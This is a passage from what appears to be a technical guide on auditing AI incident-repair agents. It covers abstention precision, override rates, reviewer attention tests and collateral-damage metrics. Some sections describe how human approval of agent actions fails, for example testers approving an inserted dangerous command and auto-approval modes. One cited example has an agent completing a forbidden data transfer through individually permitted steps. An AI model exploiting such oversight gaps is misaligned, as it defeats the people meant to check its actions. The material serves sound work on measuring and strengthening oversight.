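The comparison also requires the company to track what happens after a handover. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, argues that a deferral rate alone can't establish whether a deployment is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to the deferred cases. Where the model's hidden predictions are available, Palomba and colleagues measure the benefit of deferring by subtracting the model's accuracy on deferred cases from the human's accuracy on the same cases. On chest X-rays, deferring raised accuracy for male patients by up to 26 percentage points, but the smaller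 gains for female patients were not statistically significant. This calculation works for X-rays because a hidden prediction can be checked against the diagnosis without treating anyone, whereas a drafted restart has no known correct answer to check it against.

### Blind expert review

Experts can judge the cases where a repair is too dangerous to try. Engineers who didn't work on the incident read the record up to the moment of decision, without seeing the service's choice, and judge whether a safe repair was available. This method covers every abstention, but it produces predictions about repairs rather than observed results.

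Agreement between the experts is only partly reassuring. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that consistency among people may not mean they are correct. If all the company's engineers learned from the same manual that a certain restart is unsafe, they may all agree and be wrong.

High agreement on whether an agent *had* abstained is no evidence that experts would agree on whether it *should* have. Liu and colleagues found that three people judging the first question agreed unanimously on 91.5% of responses, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.865. Pochampally's labellers, who judged the second, agreed much less.

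The company can test its experts by asking them to predict the results of repairs it is about to try. Suppose they expect 14 of 30 repairs to work, but five of those fail and three of the others work. Their total is close to the actual 12, but they misjudged eight of the 30 cases. That would be a reason to distrust their verdicts on individual incidents, including the dangerous ones.

### Running a random sample

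The most informative method is to carry out some of the declined repairs while an engineer watches, ready to stop the repair if anything unexpected happens. This suits only cases where the company has a tested way to undo the repair and a failure would do little harm in the meantime. Repairing one of ten identical web servers might qualify, since the other nine can take over its traffic, but repairing a database with a suspect disk does not.

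In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat describes a similar use of randomness at Stripe, a payments company. Stripe's models block payments they classify as fraudulent, so the company can't observe what would have happened to those payments. Adding some randomness to these decisions lets Stripe evaluate the current model and collect unbiased training data for the next one.

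Choe and colleagues want regulators to require something similar from suppliers. An evaluator would see the hidden decision for an agreed minimum share of abstentions. They worry that suppliers may use abstention to limit liability, and cite a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that, by their account, found 16 incidents in which the system handed control back to the driver seconds before a crash.

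The company should make the random draw after the service has declined, so that the draw can't influence the decision. If an engineer refuses to run one of the chosen repairs, the case should stay in the sample with an unknown result. The refused repair is probably a risky one, so dropping the case would make the service's abstentions look less necessary than they were.

Here is the calculation for System A's 120 abstentions. Engineers class 90 as reversible and 30 as irreversible. They draw 30 of the 90 at random and run the repairs that the service had drafted, and 12 succeed. Each reversible case had a one-in-three chance of selection, so each case in the sample stands for three. This is weighting by the inverse of the sampling probability:

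- needless abstentions among reversible cases = 12 ÷ (30/90) = 36

Experts review all 30 irreversible cases and find four more needless abstentions:

- abstention precision = (120 − 36 − 4) ÷ 120 = 80/120 = 66.7%

The method needs no theory about which repairs work, but it does need a truly random draw in which each case has a known probability of selection above zero. The above-zero requirement rules out the irreversible cases. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a single success in a case with a one-in-50 chance of selection would add 50 needless abstentions to the estimate.

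#### How uncertain the estimate is

A different draw of 30 would have given a somewhat different answer. With a success rate of 40%, the standard error of the estimated 36 is:

- 90 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 29 × (1 − 30/90)) = 6.7

The last factor reduces the error because the engineers tried a third of the reversible cases. The 95% interval for needless abstentions among all the reversible cases runs from about 23 to 49. Adding the four needless abstentions the experts identified gives a precision between 56% and 78%. Running 60 repairs instead of 30 would cut the margin of error from about 11 percentage points to 5.

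This interval describes one month's abstentions. To estimate the service's long-run precision, the company should also allow for chance variation in which incidents arise. This widens the interval to roughly 53% to 80%. Neither interval accounts for mistakes by the experts.

This estimate relies heavily on the random draw. If the engineers had chosen the 30 repairs themselves, the other 60 could be quite different. D'Amour explains that a cautious way to handle such gaps is to assume first that all the unseen outcomes went one way, and then that they all went the other. If none of the 60 repairs would have worked, System A's precision would be 104/120, or 87%. If all of them would have worked, it would be 44/120, or 37%.

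#### What a failed repair proves

Eighteen of the 30 repairs failed. The service was right to decline all 18 under the system-relative standard, but some of those abstentions may have been needless under the case-based standard, because another safe repair may have existed. The 66.7% estimate is based on the assumption that none did. For each failure where the engineer then fixed the problem with a different repair from the service's list, the estimate of needless abstentions rises by three and precision falls by 2.5 points. The company should therefore record what finally fixed each incident and have someone check whether the service could have done the same.

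A success can be ambiguous too. Suppose a failed repair on these reversible systems costs twice as much as calling an engineer. Under the cost-based standard, the service should decline whenever the risk of failure exceeds 50%. In the sample, 60% of the repairs failed, so if the evidence available beforehand didn't distinguish the 12 successes from the failures, the service was right to decline those as well.

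### The doubly robust estimate

Unlike simple weighting, a doubly robust estimate uses what the company knows about the incidents it didn't sample. The company first builds a model that predicts each repair's chance of success, then uses the sampled cases to correct the model's errors.

Let *mᵢ* be the predicted chance that repair *i* would succeed, *qᵢ* its probability of selection, and *yᵢ* its result, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Adapted to declined repairs, the formula that Choe and colleagues use becomes:

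- needless abstentions = sum of *mᵢ* over all cases + sum of (*yᵢ* − *mᵢ*) ÷ *qᵢ* over the sampled cases

Suppose the model predicts 45 successes among the 90 reversible repairs, including 15 among the 30 in the sample. Only 12 of those 30 succeed, so the model overpredicted by three. Each sampled case represents three repairs, so the correction is nine and the estimate is 45 − 9 = 36, the same as before. The correction helps when the sample is unrepresentative. If the sample had happened to contain easier repairs, with 16 predicted successes instead of 15, and 12 had still succeeded, the estimate would be 45 + 3 × (12 − 16) = 33.

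When the company sets the selection probabilities itself, the estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, provided the company didn't fit the model to the cases it is correcting. A good model only makes the estimate more precise. When engineers choose which repairs to try, the company must estimate the probabilities, each case must still have had some chance of selection, and the records must include everything that affected both the engineers' choices and the results. The method then works in large samples if either the estimated probabilities or the model's predictions are right, which is where its name comes from.

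If both estimates are slightly wrong, the bias in the estimated success rate depends on the product of their errors. If each is typically off by 0.1 and every case had at least a one-in-three chance of selection, Choe and colleagues' bound puts the bias at most at about 0.1 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.03, or three percentage points.

The method was tested in 1,000 simulations, each with 2,000 inputs and two classifiers that declined cases near their decision boundaries. The table shows how often a 95% interval missed the true difference between the classifiers' counterfactual scores, which should happen 5% of the time.

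| Estimate | Linear models | Random forest | Combination of several methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 100% | 64% | 91% |
| Weighting only | 76% | 14% | 3% |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 5% | 5% |

With the combined methods, the doubly robust intervals were also half as wide as those from weighting alone. The linear models couldn't represent the pattern of abstentions or the pattern of scores, and doubly robust estimation doesn't protect against errors in both. For a company with 30 sampled repairs and known probabilities, simple weighting is a sensible starting point, because an elaborate model would have little data to learn from.

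### Drift

An estimate from March may be wrong by June even if the audit was sound. The share of should-decline cases can change, for instance after the company replaces its oldest disks. If that share falls from 10% to 5%, System A's precision drops to 49% even if its recall and over-abstention rate don't change. Tracking the share and both rates helps the company avoid retuning a service that still works as before.

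New kinds of fault are easy to miss in a small sample. If a new fault accounts for three of the 90 reversible cases, a random sample of 30 has a 29% chance of including none of them. The company could run every reversible repair for a fault it hasn't seen before and sample the rest. Each new case then counts once, while the others keep weights based on their selection probabilities.

Updates change the AI service. Barton describes a feature that added the name of the affected service to the agent's initial information. It worked in a handful of tests but made other investigations worse by bringing in irrelevant signals. Datadog now tests the agent on its full set of recorded incidents every week and whenever a new model becomes available. When it tested Claude Opus 4.5, it learned within days which kinds of investigation had improved and which had got worse.

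A service can also drift without a new model. Somarouthu's team stores engineers' corrections for the agent to use in later sessions. A fault in that process once saved raw ticket comments as lessons, and the agent then relied on them. In another case, one outdated line in a reference document led to errors on several tickets. The company should therefore record the versions of the model, the documents and the stored lessons.

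After an update, the old precision figure no longer applies, because the new version may decline different incidents. The company can still use the individual audit results by replaying the 30 sampled incidents. Where the new version would choose the same repair at the same point, the old result indicates whether that repair would have worked. The company needs a new sample to assess new abstentions.

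Small audits detect only large changes in precision. With 30 repairs a month and numbers like System A's, precision must change by about 15 points from one month to another for the difference to clearly exceed sampling error. Comparing one quarter with the next reduces that to about nine points, but changes take longer to detect.

A company that checks its results every week until a 95% interval falls below its target will raise too many false alarms, because the interval has its stated reliability only at one sample size fixed in advance. Choe and colleagues suggest confidence sequences, which are wider intervals designed to hold at all sample sizes at once (approximately, in the version they use). These allow repeated checking but rely on incidents continuing to come from the same distribution, so the company should start a new sequence after an update or a clear change in the mix of faults.

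## Human override rate as a guard metric

A company that audits 30 random declined repairs a month will be slow to notice that the service has changed. But engineers respond to the service's decisions every day, and the company can count how often engineers override those decisions. Counting overrides takes little work and lets the company notice changes sooner, though the count depends on the engineers' behavior as well as the service's.

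### Three override rates

People can override the service at three points, and each needs its own denominator:

- reversal rate = actions that people reversed ÷ actions the service carried out
- rejection rate = proposals that people rejected ÷ proposals that people decided on
- overruled-abstention rate = abstentions after which a person carried out the repair the service had drafted ÷ abstentions with a drafted repair

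A reversal or rejection suggests that the service should have declined or chosen a different repair. Suppose engineers reverse 31 of System A's 880 actions. The count doesn't show how many of the 31 were among the 20 incidents with no safe repair and how many among the 42 where the service picked the wrong repair. An overruled abstention suggests that the service declined needlessly, because the engineer took a call only to do what the service had already worked out.

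A single combined rate would hide the difference. Suppose engineers also carry out the drafted repair after 40 of System A's 120 abstentions, for a total of 71 overrides in 1,000 incidents. If the company then tunes the service to decline more often, and reversals fall by 20 while overruled abstentions rise by 20, the combined rate stays at 7.1%.

The reversal rate doesn't separate System A from System B either. If engineers catch half of the wrong actions, it is 3.5% for both. The overruled-abstention rate differs between the two systems. If engineers carried out the draft after every needless abstention and never otherwise, the rate would equal 100% minus abstention precision, which is 33.3% for System A and 70.0% for System B, though real engineers won't be this consistent.

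The company also has to define a reversal, since nobody can undo a restart. It could count any case where an engineer restores an earlier configuration or applies a different repair to the same fault within 48 hours.

Existing dashboards may not separate these events. Microsoft's *Track Incident Value*, a guide to its incident agent's reporting screen, sorts incidents into those resolved by the agent, assisted by the agent, resolved by a person, and still open. It lists no override rate. When a person resolved the incident, the agent may have declined it correctly, declined it needlessly, or tried a repair that failed.

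### Why an override is not ground truth

System A took 62 wrong actions out of 880. If reviewers catch half of them, they reverse 31 actions, a rate of 3.5%. If the same reviewers are tired the following month and catch only a fifth, they reverse about 12, a rate of 1.4%, even though the service hasn't changed. The 95% Wilson intervals are 2.5% to 5.0% and 0.8% to 2.4%, so the fall is too large to be chance, and a statistical test would make the company more confident in an improvement that didn't happen.

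Reviewers also reverse actions that were right. Let *d* be the share of wrong actions they reverse and *f* the share of correct actions they reverse. Then:

- reversal rate = (*d* × wrong actions + *f* × correct actions) ÷ all actions

Every row of this table describes System A, with its 62 wrong actions and 818 correct ones.

| Reviewers | Wrong actions reversed | Correct actions reversed | Reversal rate |
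|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Tired | 20% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Tired and distrustful | 20% | 5% | 6.1% |
| Absent | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The distrustful reviewers have the highest override rate, but only 23% of their reversals are right. They catch no more bad repairs than the tired reviewers do, and they undo about 41 good repairs.

The errors can also cancel out. If the service's wrong actions rise from 62 to 155 while the share reviewers catch falls from half to a fifth, reviewers reverse 31 actions in both cases. The reversal rate stays at 3.5%, so it doesn't show that failures have more than doubled.

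### Missed errors and approval by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how often people catch dangerous commands when they approve an AI agent's actions one by one. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, a programming agent that asks permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

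At those rates, System A's reversal rate would fall from 1.2% to 0.4% over a long shift. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose database is at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, 13.6% is very far from anything a company would call supervision.

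The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, points out that it still allowed 11%. People refused only six of the commands that the check allowed, so 110 of the 1,053 commands would have passed both the check and human review.

In ordinary use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of its plans, so they do object when the question seems worth their attention.

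Some approvals involve no person, as in "YOLO mode", a setting that approves every action automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, approval was automatic, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do. A company that counts automatic approvals in the denominator of its rejection rate will get a misleadingly low figure.

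People also supervise differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. These interruptions suggest that experienced users had moved from checking each step to stepping in when something looked wrong, although their rejection rate alone would suggest that they had stopped supervising.

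#### Better information produces more overrides

Reviewers can't reject an action because of a problem they can't see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and then asks permission to send the file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. An incident service could create a similar problem by taking a standby database offline and, ten minutes later, asking to restart the main one.

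Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers decide on 960 proposals, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens. The last column combines their figures into the rejection rate a company would see.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe proposals rejected | Safe proposals rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 26.7% |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 33.3% |
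| The action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 45.0% |

The rejection rate rose from 27% to 45% because people understood the proposals better. A manager who treated rejections as a sign of a failing agent would have been wrong. The last two screens could differ only by chance, since the adjusted gap in unsafe approvals was 7.9 points with an interval that included zero, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory.

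Half of the study's proposals were unsafe, which also makes rejecting look more useful than it would be in live work. Only 62 of System A's 880 actions were wrong. Reviewers with the first screen's error rates would reject about 28 wrong repairs and 68 correct ones, and reviewers with the last screen's error rates would reject about 47 wrong repairs and 116 correct ones. In both cases, about seven in ten rejections would block a correct repair.

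The evidence that asking people less often reduces habitual approval is mixed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action separately. Another first set rules to allow, ask about or forbid each of four kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. The second group let through 60% of the excessive actions, about 20 points more than the first. They had set most of their rules to "ask", and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

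### Overriding good advice

Hospitals have studied overrides for longer than operators of AI agents have. Their prescribing software warns doctors about wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations, but doctors can override the warning and prescribe anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Across these studies, doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

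Four of those studies, all of alerts about drug interactions, show how little the first number says about the second:

| Setting | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 2016 | About 87% | 0% |
| Intensive care, 2016–2017 | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Outpatients, 2009–2011 | 60.2% | 12.0% |
| Primary care, 2009–2011 | 60.0% | 68.2% |

Each study used its own criteria for an appropriate override, which may explain part of the contrast. The 68.2% also comes from an unusual sample, because *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* took eight overrides from each of the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often. Even so, a 60% override rate can occur whether doctors' overrides are mostly appropriate or mostly inappropriate.

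Overrides can also do harm even when nearly all of them are justified. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 medication alerts in a Seoul hospital's emergency department. Only 28 were clinically relevant. Physicians overrode 355 alerts, and reviewers considered 340 of those overrides (96%) justified. The other 15 were overrides of relevant alerts, so physicians wrongly dismissed more than half of the 28. Engineers who get 210 needless calls a month from System B could plausibly come to dismiss relevant calls in the same way.

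The Seoul study also shows how much the override rate depends on what the log records. The computer log had classified 182 of the 382 cases as not overridden because the physician cancelled the prescription after the alert. Park and colleagues read the patients' records and found that many physicians had reissued the same prescription within 48 hours. At least 155 of the 182 were actually overrides. A log would miss an override in the same way if an engineer accepted the service's handover and then ran its drafted repair an hour later.

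#### Judges and risk scores

In many US courts, software predicts whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit a crime if released, and recommends whether to release them. Judges can override the recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether the overrides in one large city improved decisions. They could only observe how defendants behaved on release if a judge had released them, which is known as the selective labels problem. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so they could use the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

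When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin flip. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The two groups overrode it at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a chief judge who saw only override rates could not have told them apart. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The weaker ones tended to detain people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

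Results from other courts differ. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time in the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which covered 1,891 cases. The recommendations did not significantly change the judges' error rates. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the same trial and found that replacing the judge with the risk score would have made decisions worse. The courts, tools and methods differ, so the studies don't strictly contradict each other. Together they suggest that whether an override helps depends heavily on who makes it and what that person knows.

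*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) distinguishes two biases behind these patterns. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's recommendations too readily, lowers the override rate, while algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore them after seeing the tool make mistakes, raises it. A middling rate could therefore come from a team with both biases. *Man and machine* found no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, and cites evidence that the scores' influence weakened over time. So reviewers don't inevitably approve by habit, at least when they are deciding on a person's liberty and don't have to make dozens of decisions an hour.

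People may also agree with a tool to protect themselves. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges saw algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame for a mistake when they could point to the algorithm. An engineer who approves a restart that the service recommended can likewise point to the service if the restart was a mistake.

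### Measuring the reviewers

Since the override rate depends on both the service and its reviewers, the company needs separate evidence about the reviewers.

#### Reasons and reading times

Each override should come with a reason, ideally chosen from a short list: no safe repair existed, the service chose the wrong repair, the timing was bad, or the engineer preferred to do it personally. Only the first two count against the service, and they separate missed abstentions from other wrong actions. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user simply wanted to take the next step alone. (Claude itself classified these reasons, so the shares are approximate.)

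Someone should check a sample of the stated reasons for overrides against what happened next, because a reason alone doesn't prove that the override was justified. Among doctors, for example, the most common reasons included "will monitor", which is only a promise and takes one click to enter.

The log should also record whether the reviewer opened the incident and for how long. If an engineer approves a database restart two seconds after it appears, without opening the evidence, the company should count the restart as unreviewed. Longer reviews aren't always better, though. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers who used a chronological log took a median of 38.6 seconds per decision and approved 32.5% of unsafe proposals, while those who saw the same facts arranged by consequence took 33.2 seconds and approved 24.2%.

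#### Inserted errors

The most direct test is to insert known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, as Anthropic did. The company could add proposals to restart a database whose log shows read errors, and disconnect the approve button so that approving them has no effect. For actions the service takes on its own, the company could add records of bad repairs to the review queue. It should leave these cases out of the override rates and never insert one during a serious outage, when a false alarm could distract an engineer from a real fault.

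The detection rate then corrects the reversal rate. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 inserted errors and reverse 31 real actions, all of them wrong, the estimate is:

- wrong actions = 31 ÷ (10/20) = 62

If tired reviewers reverse 12 actions and catch 4 of 20 inserted errors, their catch rate is 0.2. The estimated number of wrong actions is then 12 ÷ 0.2 = 60, so the apparent improvement disappears.

Twenty inserted errors give only a rough estimate. With 10 caught out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate is 30% to 70%, which puts the number of wrong actions between 44 and 104. With 50 caught out of 100, that range narrows to between 52 and 77, but few teams would tolerate 100 fake incidents a month. The company could instead pool several months if the reviewers and their workload stay about the same.

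The inserted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier to spot, reviewers will catch more of them, and the company will underestimate how many real errors get through. Mistakes from past incidents make better test cases than invented ones.

#### A second review

A second reviewer can check real decisions, including those that nobody overrode. Suppose two engineers independently examine the same 220 of System A's actions. Each correctly identifies eight wrong ones, and four are on both lists. The second engineer found four of the first one's eight, which suggests that each catches about half. The estimated total is:

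- wrong actions in the sample = 8 × 8 ÷ 4 = 16

Scaling that up to 880 actions gives 64, close to the true 62. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The calculation assumes that the two engineers' misses are unrelated. If both miss a subtle disk fault for the same reason, the estimate will be too low.

*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* offers a model for reviewing the overrides themselves. A researcher assessed 300 overrides against written criteria, an attending physician then reviewed each case, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. The sample deliberately included many frequent overriders, but the reviewers didn't know any provider's override rate. Agreement was excellent, with a kappa of 0.93. Park and colleagues' reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.28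 when they judged physicians' responses.

#### Separate rates for each type of action

An overall rate can hide a serious problem with one kind of repair. Suppose System A restarted web servers 780 times, with 11 reversals, and changed databases 100 times, with 20 reversals. The overall rate is still 3.5%, but the rate is 1.4% for web servers and 20% for databases.

The company should also compare override rates across the groups of people or types of cases affected. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) recounts that judges in Kentucky overrode a bail tool's recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, a difference that a single statewide override rate would have hidden. The tool was meant to reform bail, but it increased racial disparities and didn't increase releases overall.

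Somarouthu reports "hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs" for the Kiro team's incident agent. Without a breakdown of the corrections by type, or a count of the diagnoses that an engineer checked, we can't tell whether there were relatively few corrections because the agent was accurate or because the team was too busy to check its work.

### Is there a healthy range?

A target range for the override rate is an unreliable guard, because the rate depends on the reviewers' attention as well as the system's quality. Suppose the company treats a rate above 5% as a sign of a bad system and a rate below 2% as a sign of inattentive reviewers. System A would pass with careful reviewers but fail with tired ones. A service with 155 wrong actions would pass if its reviewers were tired enough. Claude Code's users would also pass, since they reject 3% of permission prompts, although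 the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed six dangerous commands out of seven.

A wider or higher range for the override rate wouldn't help. Both groups of judges in Angelova and colleagues' study would fall on the same side of any limit, as would the doctors who overrode 60% of alerts with very different results.

Microsoft's dashboard applies a related range to success rates, colouring each response plan (a set of instructions for one kind of incident) green at 70% or above, yellow from 40% and red below that. The guide suggests responding to a consistently low rate by adjusting the instructions or giving the agent more autonomy. But if a plan mostly covers failing disks, the agent should usually hand the incident over. Unless the dashboard counts those handovers as assistance, the plan will turn red because the agent is behaving correctly, and giving it more autonomy would be the worst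 response.

The override rate is more useful as a prompt to investigate. A clear change in either direction means that the service, the incidents or the reviewers have changed, and the detection rate helps to show which. If reversals fall while reviewers still catch half of the inserted errors, the service has probably improved. If both fall, the engineers reviewing its decisions may have too much work to check them carefully.

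### Law and standards

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of automation bias, to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor how the system operates. Neither article sets an acceptable override rate.

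The EU has postponed these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A service that repairs an ordinary company's databases is probably not high-risk, but one that serves as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure could be.

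Giving people the legal power to override an algorithm doesn't ensure that they use it well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticises a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court relied on that discretion to correct the score's errors, although judges often override such scores in punitive and racially biased ways. The paper argues that the court should have examined the algorithm's quality first.

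The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework calls for monitoring plans that include ways to appeal and override a deployed system's decisions. It also asks organisations to define, assess and document their human oversight processes. An inserted-error test is one way to assess these processes, because it measures how often the oversight works.

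## Collateral damage as a guard metric

An override rate rises only if engineers notice bad repairs. Collateral damage, the harm a repair does to previously healthy parts of the system, can appear in the monitoring data even if nobody objects. To use it as a guard metric, the company has to decide what counts as healthy and how to tell whether the repair caused the harm.

Collateral damage doesn't include harm to the faulty component itself. If restarting a slow database stops it from working at all, the company should record that separately as a failed repair. The collateral damage is to the applications that could still read from the database before the restart and now can't.

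### What counts as a healthy service

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that a company could adapt. Its system, GuardedAct, simulates the repairs that a language model proposes before running any of them. It tracks each service's error rate and its p99 latency, the time within which the service answers 99% of requests. A service is healthy if, for three ten-second checks in a row, its p99 latency is within 20% of the level before the incident and its error rate is below 1%.

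GuardedAct's simulator has looser limits for harm. It counts a service as degraded if p99 latency rises by more than 50%, or the error rate by more than 5 percentage points, compared with the moment before the repair. A service whose latency rises by 30% is therefore neither healthy nor degraded. Cai and colleagues don't say which limits their reported damage rate uses, and the choice could change that rate considerably.

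The choice of baseline also affects whether a service counts as harmed. Suppose an application normally has a p99 latency of 200 milliseconds. The fault raises it to 230, which still counts as healthy, and after the restart it reaches 340. That is 48% above the level just before the restart, within the 50% limit, but 70% above normal. It seems better to judge which services were healthy by their state just before the repair, and to measure harm against normal conditions. For an incident at nine in the morning, when traffic is usually climbing, "normal" should mean the same hour on earlier days.

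Three ten-second checks cover only half a minute, but some damage takes hours to appear. The company could check immediately after each repair, so that engineers can react, and again after one hour and after one day for the guard metric. A longer period catches more damage but also leaves more time for unrelated problems to arise.

### Counting the damage

A company can count the damage by action, by service or by severity:

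- damage rate = actions that harmed at least one healthy service ÷ all actions
- share of services harmed = healthy services harmed ÷ healthy services present, with both added up over all actions
- severity-weighted harm = sum of (traffic weight × minutes degraded) over the harmed services ÷ all actions

The traffic weight is 1 for the busiest service and 0.1 for one with a tenth of its traffic. Suppose the company runs 31 services, and each incident leaves 30 of them healthy. Over the month, 22 of System A's 880 actions each slow one service with a weight of 0.1 for ten minutes. Six of System B's 700 actions do the same, and a seventh action takes down 15 services, with an average weight of 0.4, for two hours.

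| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Damage rate | 22/880 = 2.5% | 7/700 = 1.0% |
| Share of services harmed | 22/26,400 = 0.08% | 21/21,000 = 0.10% |
| Severity-weighted harm (minutes per action) | 22/880 = 0.025 | 726/700 = 1.04 |

System B has the lower damage rate, but its severity-weighted harm is about 40 times as high. Severity best reflects what customers experience, although traffic is an imperfect guide to importance. For example, a payroll system may handle very few requests but be critical on payday.

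If the company tunes the service to act more often, the damage rate per action can fall even as the service does more harm. Suppose System A acts on 80 more of the 1,000 incidents, and one of those repairs does damage. Its damage rate per action falls from 22/880 (2.5%) to 23/960 (2.4%), but the number of harmful actions per 1,000 incidents rises from 22 to 23. A guard metric should therefore divide by all incidents, including those the service declined.

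The company also has to allow for chance. If its limit is 30 harmful actions per 1,000 incidents, System A passes with 22. But the 95% Wilson interval runs from 15 to 33, so the company can't rule out a true rate above the limit from one month's data.

### Separating the repair from the fault

When an application fails five minutes after a restart, the restart may have caused the failure, or the original fault may have spread. Leaving out services that were already unhealthy doesn't distinguish these cases, because the original fault can reach a healthy service after the repair begins.

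The clearest evidence comes from running the same fault with and without the repair. In a sandbox, the company could inject a fault 200 times and restart the database in half of the runs. If a neighbouring application fails in 12 of the 100 runs with a restart and 5 of the 100 without one, the restart raises the risk of failure by about 7 percentage points. This is a net figure, so a restart that protects the application in some runs and damages it in others could show no difference.

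On a live system, engineers can sometimes repair one part and leave the rest alone for a few minutes to see how the fault develops without the repair. Bilal and colleagues describe a canary rollout, in which a change reaches a small part of the system first and preset triggers undo it if something goes wrong. Suppose a service repairs one of ten web servers, and errors then rise from 2% to 9% on that server and from 2% to 5% on the other nine. The repair accounts for about 7 − 3 = 4 percentage points of the increase on the repaired server. This comparison fails if the repair also affects the other nine servers, for instance by sending them the repaired server's traffic.

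A single database can't be repaired in parts. If the repair is reversible, undoing it is a useful test, because services that were healthy before the repair and recover as soon as it is undone were probably harmed by it. A restart can't be undone, so someone has to judge from the logs whether it caused the damage.

Reviewers should be free to answer "can't tell". If they can't assign a cause for 6 of System A's 22 harmful actions, the company can report a damage rate of 1.8% to 2.5%. The service shouldn't make this judgement about its own repairs, because it has a conflict of interest. Language models also still struggle to separate causation from correlation when they look for the root cause of an incident, according to *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), a talk by a reliability engineer at Anthropic.

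### The GuardedAct experiment

Cai and colleagues published their test of GuardedAct in September 2026. They used a demonstration social network made up of many small services, running in 30 pods (the units in which the Kubernetes platform runs software), and injected five faults:

- a process that used 95% of the processor on the service for writing posts
- a five-second delay on the service for users' timelines
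- a memory leak in the service for home timelines
- an invalid limit on requests at the front end
- 200 milliseconds of random delay between the media service and its database

The experiment repeated each fault 100 times, for 500 trials in total, and compared four methods. "Direct" runs whatever repair the language model proposes. "Rules" applies a fixed repair to each kind of fault. "Typed" uses the same model but restricts it to five actions: restarting a service, draining it (moving its work elsewhere), shifting traffic, limiting requests and rolling back a configuration. GuardedAct adds the simulation and a gate that sends risky actions to a person.

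| | Direct | Rules | Typed | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
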